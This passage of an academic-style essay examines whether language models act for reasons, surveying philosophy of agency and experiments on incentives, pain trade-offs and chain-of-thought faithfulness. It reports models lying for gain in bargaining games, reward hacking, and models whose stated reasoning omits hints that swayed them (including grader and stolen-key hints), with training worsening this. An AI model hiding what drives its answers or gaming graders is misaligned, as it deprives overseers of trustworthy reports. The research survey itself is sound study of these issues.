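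On Davidson's account, acting for a reason takes a desire as well as a belief. Othello-GPT represents the board, but this does not show that it wants to win, and it was trained to continue lists of moves, not to win. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is unsettled whether language models have desires. They say the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. Models' behavior in games suggests that their outputs might be stable enough, but the evidence is inconclusive.

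Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, are somewhat more willing to attribute beliefs and desires to models. They rely on relatively undemanding accounts such as Jerry Fodor's, on which believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in causing behaviour. A model with such states would have a simple kind of belief, even if human beliefs also involve emotion and self-awareness. But they treat rational deliberation and moral agency as much more demanding. Their argument could therefore support attributing to a model the beliefs and desires that Davidson requires, but not the reflection that Dung describes.

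### Responding to reasons without starting to act

Sekatskaya goes further and argues that current language models are weakly reasons-responsive. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. For example, if a friend asks what you think of his mediocre novel, you can't be both completely honest and as encouraging as he would like. She argues that no fixed rule could handle all such cases, so a model must track what its users want and weigh it against other considerations. She then asks why a model that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't also respond to its own.

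She is probably right about weak responsiveness, but the standard is so low that a man who would refuse a basketball ticket at $1,000 but buy it at $1,001 also meets it. To be moderately responsive, a model would have to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern. Her last step is also doubtful, because a good car salesman knows why his customer needs a bigger car, but that does not give him a reason to buy one himself.

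Language models rarely start anything on their own. Sekatskaya observes that every animal that can plan can also initiate action, because animals had to find food and avoid predators long before any could think complex thoughts. Language models learned from human writing instead, so they can reason at length but do nothing until someone prompts them. She attributes this passivity to how companies have built the models, and expects it to change as companies connect them to systems that run continuously. When Dung wrote, chatbots could only produce text for people to act on, but models now also work as agents that edit files and run commands.

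The patients with auto-activation deficit rarely start anything either, yet we would not conclude that the professor had no reason for the answers he gave his neurologist. A model's passivity is no better evidence that it lacks reasons, but it makes the model's responses harder to interpret, because an instruction might be working as a cue. We also know that the professor once acted on reasons without prompting, because he was very active before his strokes, and we have no such history for a language model.

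It is also unclear whether the agent would be the computer, the trained model, or a single conversation. Sekatskaya follows Beckmann and Butlin, who favour something close to the conversation because information and plans carry over from one step to the next within it. Suppose the model promises Priya on Monday to check on her refund on Friday. If nothing preserves the promise, the Friday conversation will contain no trace of it. A person who forgets a promise still has the reason it gave her, but it is doubtful that the agent that made Monday's promise is present on Friday to have that reason. On Sekatskaya's account, a fully fledged digital agent would need a lasting memory and a character that changes only slowly.

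### Does sampling rule out choosing?

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

The sum covers all possible tokens, and the temperature, T, controls how much the higher scores dominate. Suppose the only candidates for the first word of the reply to Priya are "Unplug", with a score of 3, and "Thanks", with a score of 1. The probability of "Unplug" is 98 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 88 per cent at 1 and 73 per cent at 2. The system then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities.

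In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that sampling an output is not making a choice. Randomness makes the reply less predictable without making the model its author. Keshet holds that a morally responsible agent must have commitments, which requires having mental states that mean something to the agent itself and being able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of the meaning of a model's outputs. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding.

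Keshet is right that randomness does not produce agency, but it does not rule agency out either. If the company removed the random draw by making the model always pick the highest-scoring token, it would be just as hard to tell whether the model acts for reasons. The answer depends on what determines the scores. If "Unplug" gets a high score because the model represents the heater as dangerous, the danger has influenced the reply before any sampling takes place.

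Keshet also claims that statistical correlations, not reasons, determine what a model does. Grzankowski and colleagues reply to claims of this kind, which they call debunking arguments. A statistical explanation rules out an explanation in terms of reasons only if the two compete and the statistical one is better, and often they don't compete. Someone could explain Nora's departure from the bar by describing her neurons, and it would still be true that she left because of her promise. Training a model to predict text doesn't prevent it from learning to reason, since some text, such as the last line of a logic problem, is hard to predict without reasoning. And "it is only predicting the next token" fits anything a model might write, so it doesn't help predict what the model will write.

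They are also cautious about drawing conclusions from a model's mistakes. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother died instead. The familiar wording seems to have cued the answer. But people often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that the ark was Noah's. We don't conclude that they never respond to what a question says.

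Grzankowski and colleagues accept that one debunking argument is plausible. Human writing contains many reports of conscious experience, so training on it could fully explain why a model produces them. Much the same seems true of stated reasons, because people also write a lot about why they did things. If the model tells Priya that it mentioned the plug because sparks can start a fire, that is only weak evidence that the risk of fire influenced its reply. On Schlosser's account, the readiness to cite a consideration must help produce the action, but a model could have learned to give excellent explanations that don't help produce its actions.

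### Prompts and imposed goals

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* bases a different objection on Descartes's view of human speech. People can say an unlimited number of new things, and what they say suits the situation although no identifiable stimulus determines it. Language models can also produce an unlimited number of new sentences, but they do so only in response to an input, and they always respond to one. The paper makes the same point about agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which gathers information, acts and checks the results in a loop. A user's request starts the loop, and everything the agent does serves that request. According to the paper, adding random inputs would not help, because speech that is free has to be appropriate as well as unpredictable.

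This identifies a real limitation. Nora might remember her promise with nothing to remind her, but a model can't remember anything when nobody is running it. Even so, depending on inputs is compatible with acting for reasons, since an agent responds to reasons only if its behaviour depends on its situation. If the model gave Priya the same advice whether or not her heater was sparking, it would be less responsive to reasons. The test is whether the model responds to the danger the email describes or merely to a familiar word, and it could do either when prompted by an email.

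The objection also assumes that human speech is not caused in any ordinary scientific sense. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* defends this by arguing that psychologists can usually name the stimulus for a remark only after hearing the remark, and that naming it then explains nothing. That is a fair criticism of simple theories of stimulus and response, but our inability to identify a cause is weak evidence that there isn't one. And on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, an agent can respond to reasons even if earlier events caused everything she does.

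Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, object that the goals of AI systems come from outside. A bacterium that swims towards food is keeping itself alive, whereas an AI system pursues an objective that its designers chose. They argue that an autonomous agent must be able to set its own goals, choose among worthwhile options and reflect critically on its values. A man stuck in a pit who can decide only whether to drink his last water now or later has no worthwhile options, so he is not directing his own life. They compare current AI systems, whose training has imposed values they can't critically revise, to people with a severely oppressive upbringing.

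This comparison suggests that the objection is about autonomy rather than acting for reasons. Suppose a woman grew up believing that her husband should make all her decisions, and she asks his permission to visit her sister. Her motivating reason for asking is that she thinks he is entitled to decide. We accept that she is acting for a reason, but doubt that the value behind it is really her own. A model with imposed values might be in the same position. The corner-seeker's designers didn't intend its goal, but training still gave it that goal, and it may have no way to give it up.

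### An aim fixed from outside

Sripada turns this worry into an argument about moral responsibility. He imagines an agent whose reward function assigns 10 to cheese and 0 to grapes. The agent might get grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about which action leads to which food. But if its estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. Sripada concludes that it cannot knowingly and competently choose grapes. If its reward function instead favoured harming people over helping them, it could not knowingly and competently choose to help, so it would seem wrong to blame it for the harm.

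The agent also can't learn that its goal is wrong, because learning requires a standard of success, and in reinforcement learning that standard is the reward function. It can learn from experience that a certain path is a bad way to reach the cheese, but no experience can give it evidence that cheese was the wrong thing to want.

Sripada considers several ways to give the agent more freedom. Making its world more complicated would leave the reward function unchanged, and adding randomness would only make the agent less predictable. A higher-level reward function could let it select a new lower-level one, but the higher-level function would still be fixed. Designers could also reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and leave it to work out what that is. Such an agent might start out deceiving people and stop when it realised that it could not rationally want everyone to deceive.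 But if its designers had instead rewarded it for doing whatever its selfish interests required, it could follow the same argument against deception without being moved by it.

A more subtle reply compares the agent with someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule. If she gives a true hypothesis a 1 per cent chance, and then makes four independent observations that are each ten times more likely if it is true, she ends up about 99 per cent confident in it. Her starting point hardly matters in the end, so perhaps an agent's original reward function does not matter either. Sripada answers that her changing beliefs correspond to the values the agent learns for its actions, whereas the reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy that makes some beliefs better than others, which evidence does not change.

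The argument is convincing for agents like the warehouse planner, which choose actions using an explicit reward function. But it relies partly on the word "competently". If acting competently means choosing whatever brings the most reward, then choosing grapes is incompetent by definition. The argument also seems less damaging when the reward function is good. We tend to admire a woman who could never bring herself to betray a friend, and an agent that could not knowingly do wrong would be a little like her.

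The selfish agent is a problem for Fischer and Ravizza too. They claim that an agent that can react to one reason to act otherwise can react to any such reason. The selfish agent understands the argument against deception and would stop deceiving people to avoid a fine. On their view, it could then also stop for the sake of its victims, but its design rules this out. Such an agent would be a counterexample to their claim, and would show that an agent's response to a fine is not enough to infer that it can respond to moral reasons.

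How far the argument applies to a trained language model is uncertain, because the model does not look up a reward before it answers, and its aims may differ from the ones its training rewarded. A corner-seeker might know where the cheese is and still walk past it, giving up a reward. That hardly makes it free, because training has fixed its attachment to the corner as firmly as it could have fixed an attachment to the cheese. A model with several aims might be able to use some of them to criticise others, as a person does when she decides that her ambition is making her a bad friend. Experiments are needed to find out whether such criticism changes what a model does.

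Sripada thinks that people may be reinforcement learners as well. Biology might give a child a liking for company and athletic displays, but no interest in any particular football team. If he watches games with his father and friends, he may come to care about the Detroit Lions for their own sake. If all human agency works like this, Sripada's argument implies that nobody is truly responsible for anything they do, whether or not determinism is true. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether human agency does work like this.

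The argument therefore separates machines from people only if people are not reinforcement learners. It also does not show that such agents lack reasons. A fan who drives through the snow to see the Lions play has a reason for the trip, even if he never chose the preferences that made him a fan.

### Responsibility and moral standing

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps in the debate over whether machines can be moral agents. One camp thinks a sufficiently complex system could have the rationality and normative judgement that moral agency requires. The other thinks current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons rather than merely in accordance with them. Acting for reasons would meet only the last of these requirements.

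Fischer and Ravizza also require a responsible agent to recognise moral reasons, and to have come to see itself, on good evidence, as the source of what it does and a fair target for resentment. A model might warn Priya because her heater is dangerous and still meet neither condition. Keshet concludes that responsibility for what models do stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. Much of that responsibility would remain even if a model were responsible too, just as an employer has to answer for how she supervises a competent adult.

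Moral standing is a separate question. An agent has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that we can wrong it. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a machine might be responsible to a limited degree without having any standing. They imagine a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people, and a much more capable system that reasons this way in a wide range of new situations. Such a system might have duties to us, but they think we can have duties only to conscious beings, so we would have none to it.

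Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that an agent could have moral standing because it governs itself, even if it has no feelings. He imagines Artemis, who might be a robot or an alien. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is worth doing, and acts on them. She is well informed, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen considers this enough for autonomy. He assumes that Artemis responds to reasons reliably, so the weak responsiveness that Sekatskaya attributes to current models would not be enough to put them in the same position.

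One might doubt that someone without feelings could act for reasons at all. Quinn's man is disposed to turn on radios, but that disposition does not make sense of what he does. Mogensen replies that either a feeling or a belief that turning on the radio would do some good could make sense of it. Artemis can have beliefs of that kind. The professor with auto-activation deficit, who taught without pleasure because he thought he ought to, may be a partial human example.

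Mogensen then argues that nothing can be good or bad for Artemis herself, because she does not feel drawn to anything. On most theories of welfare, what is good for someone involves a feeling, such as pleasure, happiness or an attraction to what she desires. Mogensen thinks a lawyer is mistaken if he sincerely believes that life in a small town would be best for him but becomes glum whenever he visits one. Philosophers who think knowledge or achievement is good for people regardless of how they feel may disagree with Mogensen's conclusion about Artemis.

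Even so, we could wrong Artemis. Some of our duties to people come from respect for their decisions rather than concern for their welfare. Secretly adding meat to a vegan housemate's stew wrongs her even if she needs the protein and is vegan for moral reasons unrelated to her own good. Mogensen also thinks it would be monstrous to kill any number of agents like Artemis to give a hamster a juicy berry, and their autonomy would explain why.

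That intuition is strongest if we picture Artemis as conscious, but Mogensen leaves open whether she has to be. Autonomy might require consciousness, for example if only conscious experience can justify beliefs about one's surroundings. A machine without consciousness would then lack standing because it was not autonomous. If autonomy does not require consciousness, denying standing to an autonomous machine because it has no experiences may be a kind of prejudice.

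The objection about imposed goals matters more here than it did for acting for reasons. Training shapes a model's values without its consent, whereas Artemis's values did not come from a process that bypassed her control over her own mind. But a small child does not consent to her upbringing either, and at first she has little control over her own mind to bypass. If we count her as autonomous later, it is largely because she becomes able to examine what she was taught and reject some of it. A model would presumably need the same ability.

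Even if a machine met all of Mogensen's conditions, our duties to it would differ from our duties to most people. Mogensen points out that someone who asks for money to buy food has a claim on our help, but if she wants the money for her church, she doesn't have the same claim, even if the church matters more to her than eating. He takes this to show that our duties to help others depend on their welfare. So although we could wrong Artemis by interfering with her decisions or destroying her, we would not have the same duty to help her get what she wants.

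## What happens when language models are offered incentives

Researchers have promised dozens of language models rewards in prompts, much like Priya's $200 tip. A promised reward often changes which option a model picks, but it seldom makes the model do a task better.

### Preferences that don't improve the work

When researchers repeatedly ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, its answers usually fit a single ranking. Some rankings are worrying, since models may value people of some nationalities above others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such preferences motivate models to act.

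They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or government policies. One outcome might be saving 60 giant pandas, for example, and another saving two humans. They then fitted each model's choices with a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which the value of each outcome fluctuates around an average, u. In its standard form, the probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is

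P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where σ² measures how much an outcome's value fluctuates and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability. If both variances are 0.5, a gap of 1 between the averages means that the language model will choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 98 per cent.

Zhou and Ackerman kept back some of the pairs to check the rankings, which predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices on average. This is partly because many pairs differed in how many people or animals would be saved, and it is easy to predict that a model will prefer to save more. But the rankings also predicted 92.1 per cent of choices between policies, which involved no such numbers. (Two of the models ranked saving one artificial intelligence about level with saving one cockroach.)

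The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote two entries for the same task. One prompt promised an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, such as saving 60 humans, and the other promised one from the bottom third, such as saving a cockroach.

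Three other language models judged which entry in each pair was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised. They judged every pair in both orders to offset any bias towards the first entry, and the majority verdict decided the winner. Leaving out ties, the entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for those entries.

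### Why the null result is informative

By itself, this result could mean that the tasks left no room for improvement, that the judges couldn't recognise better work, or that models are unaffected by any information about sponsors in a prompt. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made three other comparisons using the same tasks and judges.

| Difference between the two prompts | Whose wins count | Win rate | 95% interval |
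|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a dispreferred one | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An exhortation to do well or none | Exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause or no cause | Harmful cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In the exhortation test, both prompts promised to fund care at a children's hospital, but one also stressed that the competition was important and that the model needed to perform well. The added emphasis improved the entries in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. The models don't simply ignore what a sponsor will fund, because they wrote worse entries when the sponsor would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman excluded outright refusals.

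Weak incentives don't seem to explain why the models failed to write better for the outcomes they preferred. Larger gaps in the rankings did not reliably produce larger advantages, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with no prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help either. The models were capable of better writing, because exhortation had easily beaten the ordinary prompt, while entries written for preferred outcomes did no better than entries written from that prompt.

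A small effect remains possible. More than half of the main comparisons ended in ties, and the interval includes true win rates up to 53.6 per cent. Even at that rate, the advantage would be less than a seventh of that from exhortation.

A more serious concern is that the judges were language models and tended to prefer longer entries. Exhortation added about 66 words to the average report on a technical failure, so some of the apparent improvement may be closer to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without achieving the task's purpose. The judges' preference for length does not explain the null result, however. A preferred outcome changed the length of the same reports by less than two words, so it hardly affected the writing, regardless of how the judges scored it.

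Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not desires that motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is well supported for writing tasks, but the second is more doubtful because preferences could do harm through choices alone. A model that valued some nationalities above others could treat visa applicants unfairly even if it wrote equally good letters to all of them. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well the models performed tasks.

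### Tips, threats and piece rates

Many people believe that models give better answers when offered tips or threatened, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that threats tend to work. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models with difficult science and engineering questions. Some prompts offered a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, and others threatened to punch the model or kick a puppy if it answered wrong.

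Neither tips nor threats had a meaningful overall effect on accuracy. Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, but there was no reliable way to predict which questions a prompt would help. Each question was asked 25 times per prompt, and there were thousands of comparisons, so chance alone would probably produce some swings that large. Someone who tried a tip on a few questions could easily conclude that it worked.

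In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Some of the models were much newer than those Meincke and colleagues had used. Accuracy was 68.6 per cent when the prompt offered $0.50 for each correct answer, 68.1 per cent when it ruled out payment, and 68.5 per cent when it didn't mention money. Asking the models to act as human participants made no difference.

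Belotti and colleagues explain this by saying that a model runs a fixed computation for each query and so always makes its maximum effort. That is hard to reconcile with Zhou and Ackerman's results, because their models wrote longer and better entries when exhorted. A model may do about the same amount of computation for each token, but it can produce more tokens or choose better ones.

The experiment also gave the models little opportunity to try harder, because Belotti and colleagues had set adjustable reasoning to high and limited the length of each response. Average accuracy was at least 90 per cent on four of the tasks, including 100 per cent on addition. The models had plenty of room to improve on sudoku, where average accuracy was 25 per cent, but extra effort may not help a model that misreads the grid. The result is good evidence that offering money does not help on such tasks, but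 weaker evidence than Zhou and Ackerman's that models lack motivation.

### Choosing a task and doing it

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reaches the more positive conclusion that models behave as if they have motivation. Five models rated how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave similar ratings when asked twice. In separate sessions, they also tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher.

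The researchers then offered the models a choice between two tasks and attached an incentive or a discouraging remark to one of them. Without the incentive or remark, the models chose that task half the time. They chose it 81.1 per cent of the time when success would earn $1,000, and 12.5 per cent of the time when the prompt described it as futile. When the prompt threatened punishment, they chose it 62.1 per cent of the time on average, but GPT-4o chose it only 43.2 per cent of the time. The threat results are hard to interpret because a threat could be a reason to avoid the task or a sign that the user badly wants it done.

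Money and threats also raised the motivation that the models reported, but improved the work of only some models. Threatening to take money away usually worked better than offering it. Discouragement had a much more consistent effect, reducing both effort and quality.

However, one of the discouraging prompts included the words "there is no point in trying hard". This is close to an instruction not to try, so a model that wrote less may simply have been following it.

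The models' reports are also weak evidence of motivation. Reported motivation correlated with the quality of the work, at between 0.33 and 0.41, but only across different tasks. A model may both report little motivation to count to a billion and do it badly because the task is impossible in a 1,000-token response. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which no chatbot can do. They seem more likely to be repeating what people say about volunteering than reporting their own state. The models Nahum and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

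Even so, their results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. If the company's model had to decide which of two emails to answer first, it might choose Priya's because of the $200 in it. Once the model starts writing to her, the $200 gives it no information about what a better answer would contain. An incentive can determine a choice just by distinguishing the options, but it can improve a piece of work only by making the model look for ways to do it better.

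A language model's preferences don't always carry over from one kind of choice to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers in preference tests with their decisions in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the tests than in the games.

### Trading points for pain

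If an animal will put up with uncomfortable temperatures for better food, but only up to a point, biologists take this as some evidence that it feels pleasure or pain. Keeling, Street and colleagues adapted this test for nine language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024). Each model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points, with the goal of maximising them. The prompt added that choosing 3 would cause a moment of pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10. In a version without the pain, all nine models chose 3 every time.

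The researchers described the effect of the pain with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁x)))

Here p is the probability that the model chooses 3, x is the intensity of the pain, and the two βs are numbers fitted to the model's choices. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β₁ was −2.79, so each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by about 0.06. If it had a 91 per cent chance of choosing 3 at one intensity, it would have about a 38 per cent chance at an intensity one point higher.

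Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the points when the pain was mild and gave them up when it was intense. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain of any intensity. A second experiment offered pleasure for choosing 2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave up points for the pleasure.

Some of the behaviour would be strange if the models were avoiding something unpleasant. When Keeling and colleagues described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ gave up points to avoid intense pain but went back to taking them when the pain was "excruciating". They suggest that some models represent how strongly feelings like pain motivate people, but they don't claim that models feel pain. A model could learn to do that from text about people, without having any motive of its own to avoid pain.

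*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extends the experiment and addresses this problem, warning that models may rely on the everyday meanings of "pain" and "pleasure" or just compare intensities. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) adds that a model might be following instructions or a learned social script. It also examines a model's internal processing to trace how the description of pain affects its choice.

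*The Pain Axis* (2026) added a pattern of activity associated with pain directly to models' internal states, rather than describing pain in a prompt. The larger models then did things that harmed the user. This shows that the pattern can influence behaviour, at least in the three sizes of one model family tested, but not that it works as a penalty, which an agent would change its behaviour to avoid.

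### Incentives that change the score

Models respond strongly to some incentives. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in six situations that tempted them to mislead others. The paper distinguishes binding incentives, which change what a model can gain, from verbal ones, which only restate its objective.

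Their clearest binding incentive was a fine for lying. Two agents divided 100 units of a resource after stating how much they valued it, and each received a share in proportion to its stated value:

share = 100 × sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose the true values are 10 and 90. If both agents are honest, the first agent receives 10 units. If it states a value of 810 instead, it receives 90, a gain of 80. Zaman and colleagues set the fine at 0, 80 or 250. A fine of 80 would cancel the gain in this example, and a fine of 250 exceeds anything an agent could gain by lying.

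With a fine of 250, the five models that reason before they answer almost stopped lying. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed. Zaman and colleagues suggest that Llama was not working out whether lying would leave it better off.

The verbal incentives seemed to change behaviour much less. In one situation, a model sorted emails for a manager, and the prompt said that messages on a certain topic would count against the model's performance. Zaman and colleagues measured how steeply behaviour changed as each incentive grew stronger. The average slopes were 0.250 and 0.181 for the two binding incentives and between 0.010 and 0.079 for the four verbal ones. They conclude that verbal incentives are inert unless they are built into the structure of the task.

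Some models did respond to the verbal incentive in the email task, so "inert" is too strong. The slopes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 were 0.203 and 0.187, both slightly higher than the average for one of the binding incentives. The overall average was low partly because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hardly changed their behaviour. Zaman and colleagues tested binding and verbal incentives in different situations, and they caution that the resulting slopes are not directly comparable. A better test would use the bargaining game for both kinds of incentive, replacing the fine in some rounds with a statement that evaluators value honesty.

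The fine was also only text in a prompt, and no model lost anything outside the game. But it changed what the model would gain in the game. The models that responded to it resemble the warehouse planner, which adapts as soon as its rewards change. These models can be very sensitive to an incentive that is part of the task.

A smaller experiment suggests that praise can work in a similar way. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave maths problems to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Some prompts praised caution under uncertainty, and others praised confident, concise answers. With more reasoning, the model solved 19 of 24 problems when the prompt praised caution and 16 when it praised confidence. With less reasoning, it solved 15 with either prompt. It also made eight confident errors when the prompt praised confidence, compared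 with four when it praised caution.

A difference of three answers could easily be chance. The change in the kind of error is more likely to be a real effect, but it does not show that the model wanted praise. Each prompt also described the sort of answer that would be rewarded, so the model could have followed the description without any interest in the reward.

### A resemblance to apathy

The results for language models and apathetic patients look similar in one respect, although none of these researchers compares them. Both groups did more when prompted, but incentives made no difference. In *Disconnecting force from money*, patients with auto-activation deficit squeezed a handle as hard as the experimenters told them to, but no harder for more money. Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote better when exhorted to, but not when promised an outcome they had ranked highly.

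If the sponsor's promise is true, saving 60 people is also a strong reason to write a good essay. A model that ranks saving them above saving a cockroach, yet writes equally well for either, seems to be receptive to the reason but not reactive to it. But as with the patients, our evidence of receptivity comes mainly from asking questions. Zhou and Ackerman asked the model to compare two outcomes when they tested its preferences, but each writing prompt mentioned only one. The model may therefore never have considered how much better one outcome was than the other while writing.

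The comparison with apathy also has several weaknesses. A patient in a laboratory can reasonably expect to be paid and can spend the money. A model has no proof that anyone will pay, and it may treat the sponsor as part of a fictional exercise. Ignoring the promise would then be sensible, just as it would be sensible for a depressed patient not to squeeze harder for money he knew was imaginary.

Disbelief doesn't easily explain all the results, though. The models had no more proof that a sponsor would fund a harmful cause than that it would donate to a charity, yet they wrote worse when the prompt mentioned a harmful cause. Perhaps training has made them write guardedly about harmful topics, whatever they expect to happen. An experimenter could test the effect of disbelief by letting a model check a charity's accounts and see that earlier winning entries had led to donations. If the model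 then wrote better for the outcomes it preferred, that would suggest its earlier indifference came from doubt more than from apathy.

Effort also means something different for patients and models. Squeezing a handle is tiring, so a patient has a reason to hold back, which money can outweigh. As far as anyone knows, a model gives up nothing it cares about by writing a better essay, so an incentive would have no reluctance to overcome. A model might also already be doing its best, as Belotti and colleagues believe. That may be true of simple arithmetic, but on most of Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks, models did better when exhorted, so they had not already been doing their best.

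If effort is no burden to a model, it is puzzling that exhortation helps. The most likely explanation is that the model treats an exhortation as part of the task's specification. A request for a world-class essay specifies how ambitious the essay should be, which a simple request for an essay does not. Similarly, a cook might make a plain sandwich for one customer and a much better one for another who asks for the best in the house, without being more motivated the second time. The promise to save 60 people, by contrast, gives the model no information about what sort of essay to write.

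An experimenter could separate motivation from specification by giving every model the same detailed description of an excellent essay and adding an exhortation to half of the prompts. If the exhortation no longer improved the essays, it had probably helped before by specifying what to write. The experimenter could then keep the description and vary what the sponsor promised. A model that matched the description more closely when more lives were at stake would be responding to the incentive, because the description already specified what to write.

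## Whether a model acts on cues, grades or the reasons it states

The incentive experiments changed a prompt and compared what models did. This is harder than asking a model why it gave an answer, or reading the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. But a model's explanation can be sensible even when something else produced the answer.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

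Researchers can check a model's explanation if they know what changed its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions for two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning mentioned it in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

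Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this work to 12 models, most of them open-weight. Each model answered a multiple-choice question first without a hint, then with one that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. Young also tried a second method, which accepted any mention of the hint found by a keyword search and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

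| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
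| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor. The models' reasoning nearly always mentioned him, but in almost half the cases Claude Sonnet 4 did not classify it as depending on him. A model's reasoning can therefore mention the consideration that changed its answer and still read as if the model had reached the answer independently.

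Most of these hints are evidence as well as cues. A professor's opinion is some evidence about the right answer, so a model that follows it may be acting on a reason, even if it conceals this. Young also tested something closer to a pure cue by reordering the options so that the wrong answer always came first. This produced only 186 switches in almost 6,000 attempts, whereas the stolen answer key produced 3,232. The hints that the models left out were usually information they had used, rather than meaningless features that had triggered the answer.

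The percentages also depend on how researchers plant the hints. In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints that influenced it, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. Users may see far fewer acknowledgements than researchers do, since a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer and they kept their replies short.

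Training can widen the gap between a model's behaviour and its stated reasons. Chen and colleagues found that a model rewarded in training for exploiting hints came to exploit them more often, but mentioned them in under 2 per cent of cases.

### Reports of choices that nobody made

An explanation can also describe a decision that never took place. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers across runs were spread over the list. They had made no secret choice. A model's internal state depends on the text so far, which was identical in every run until the question came, so nothing in the model could have distinguished a run that ended in "3" from one that ended in "7".

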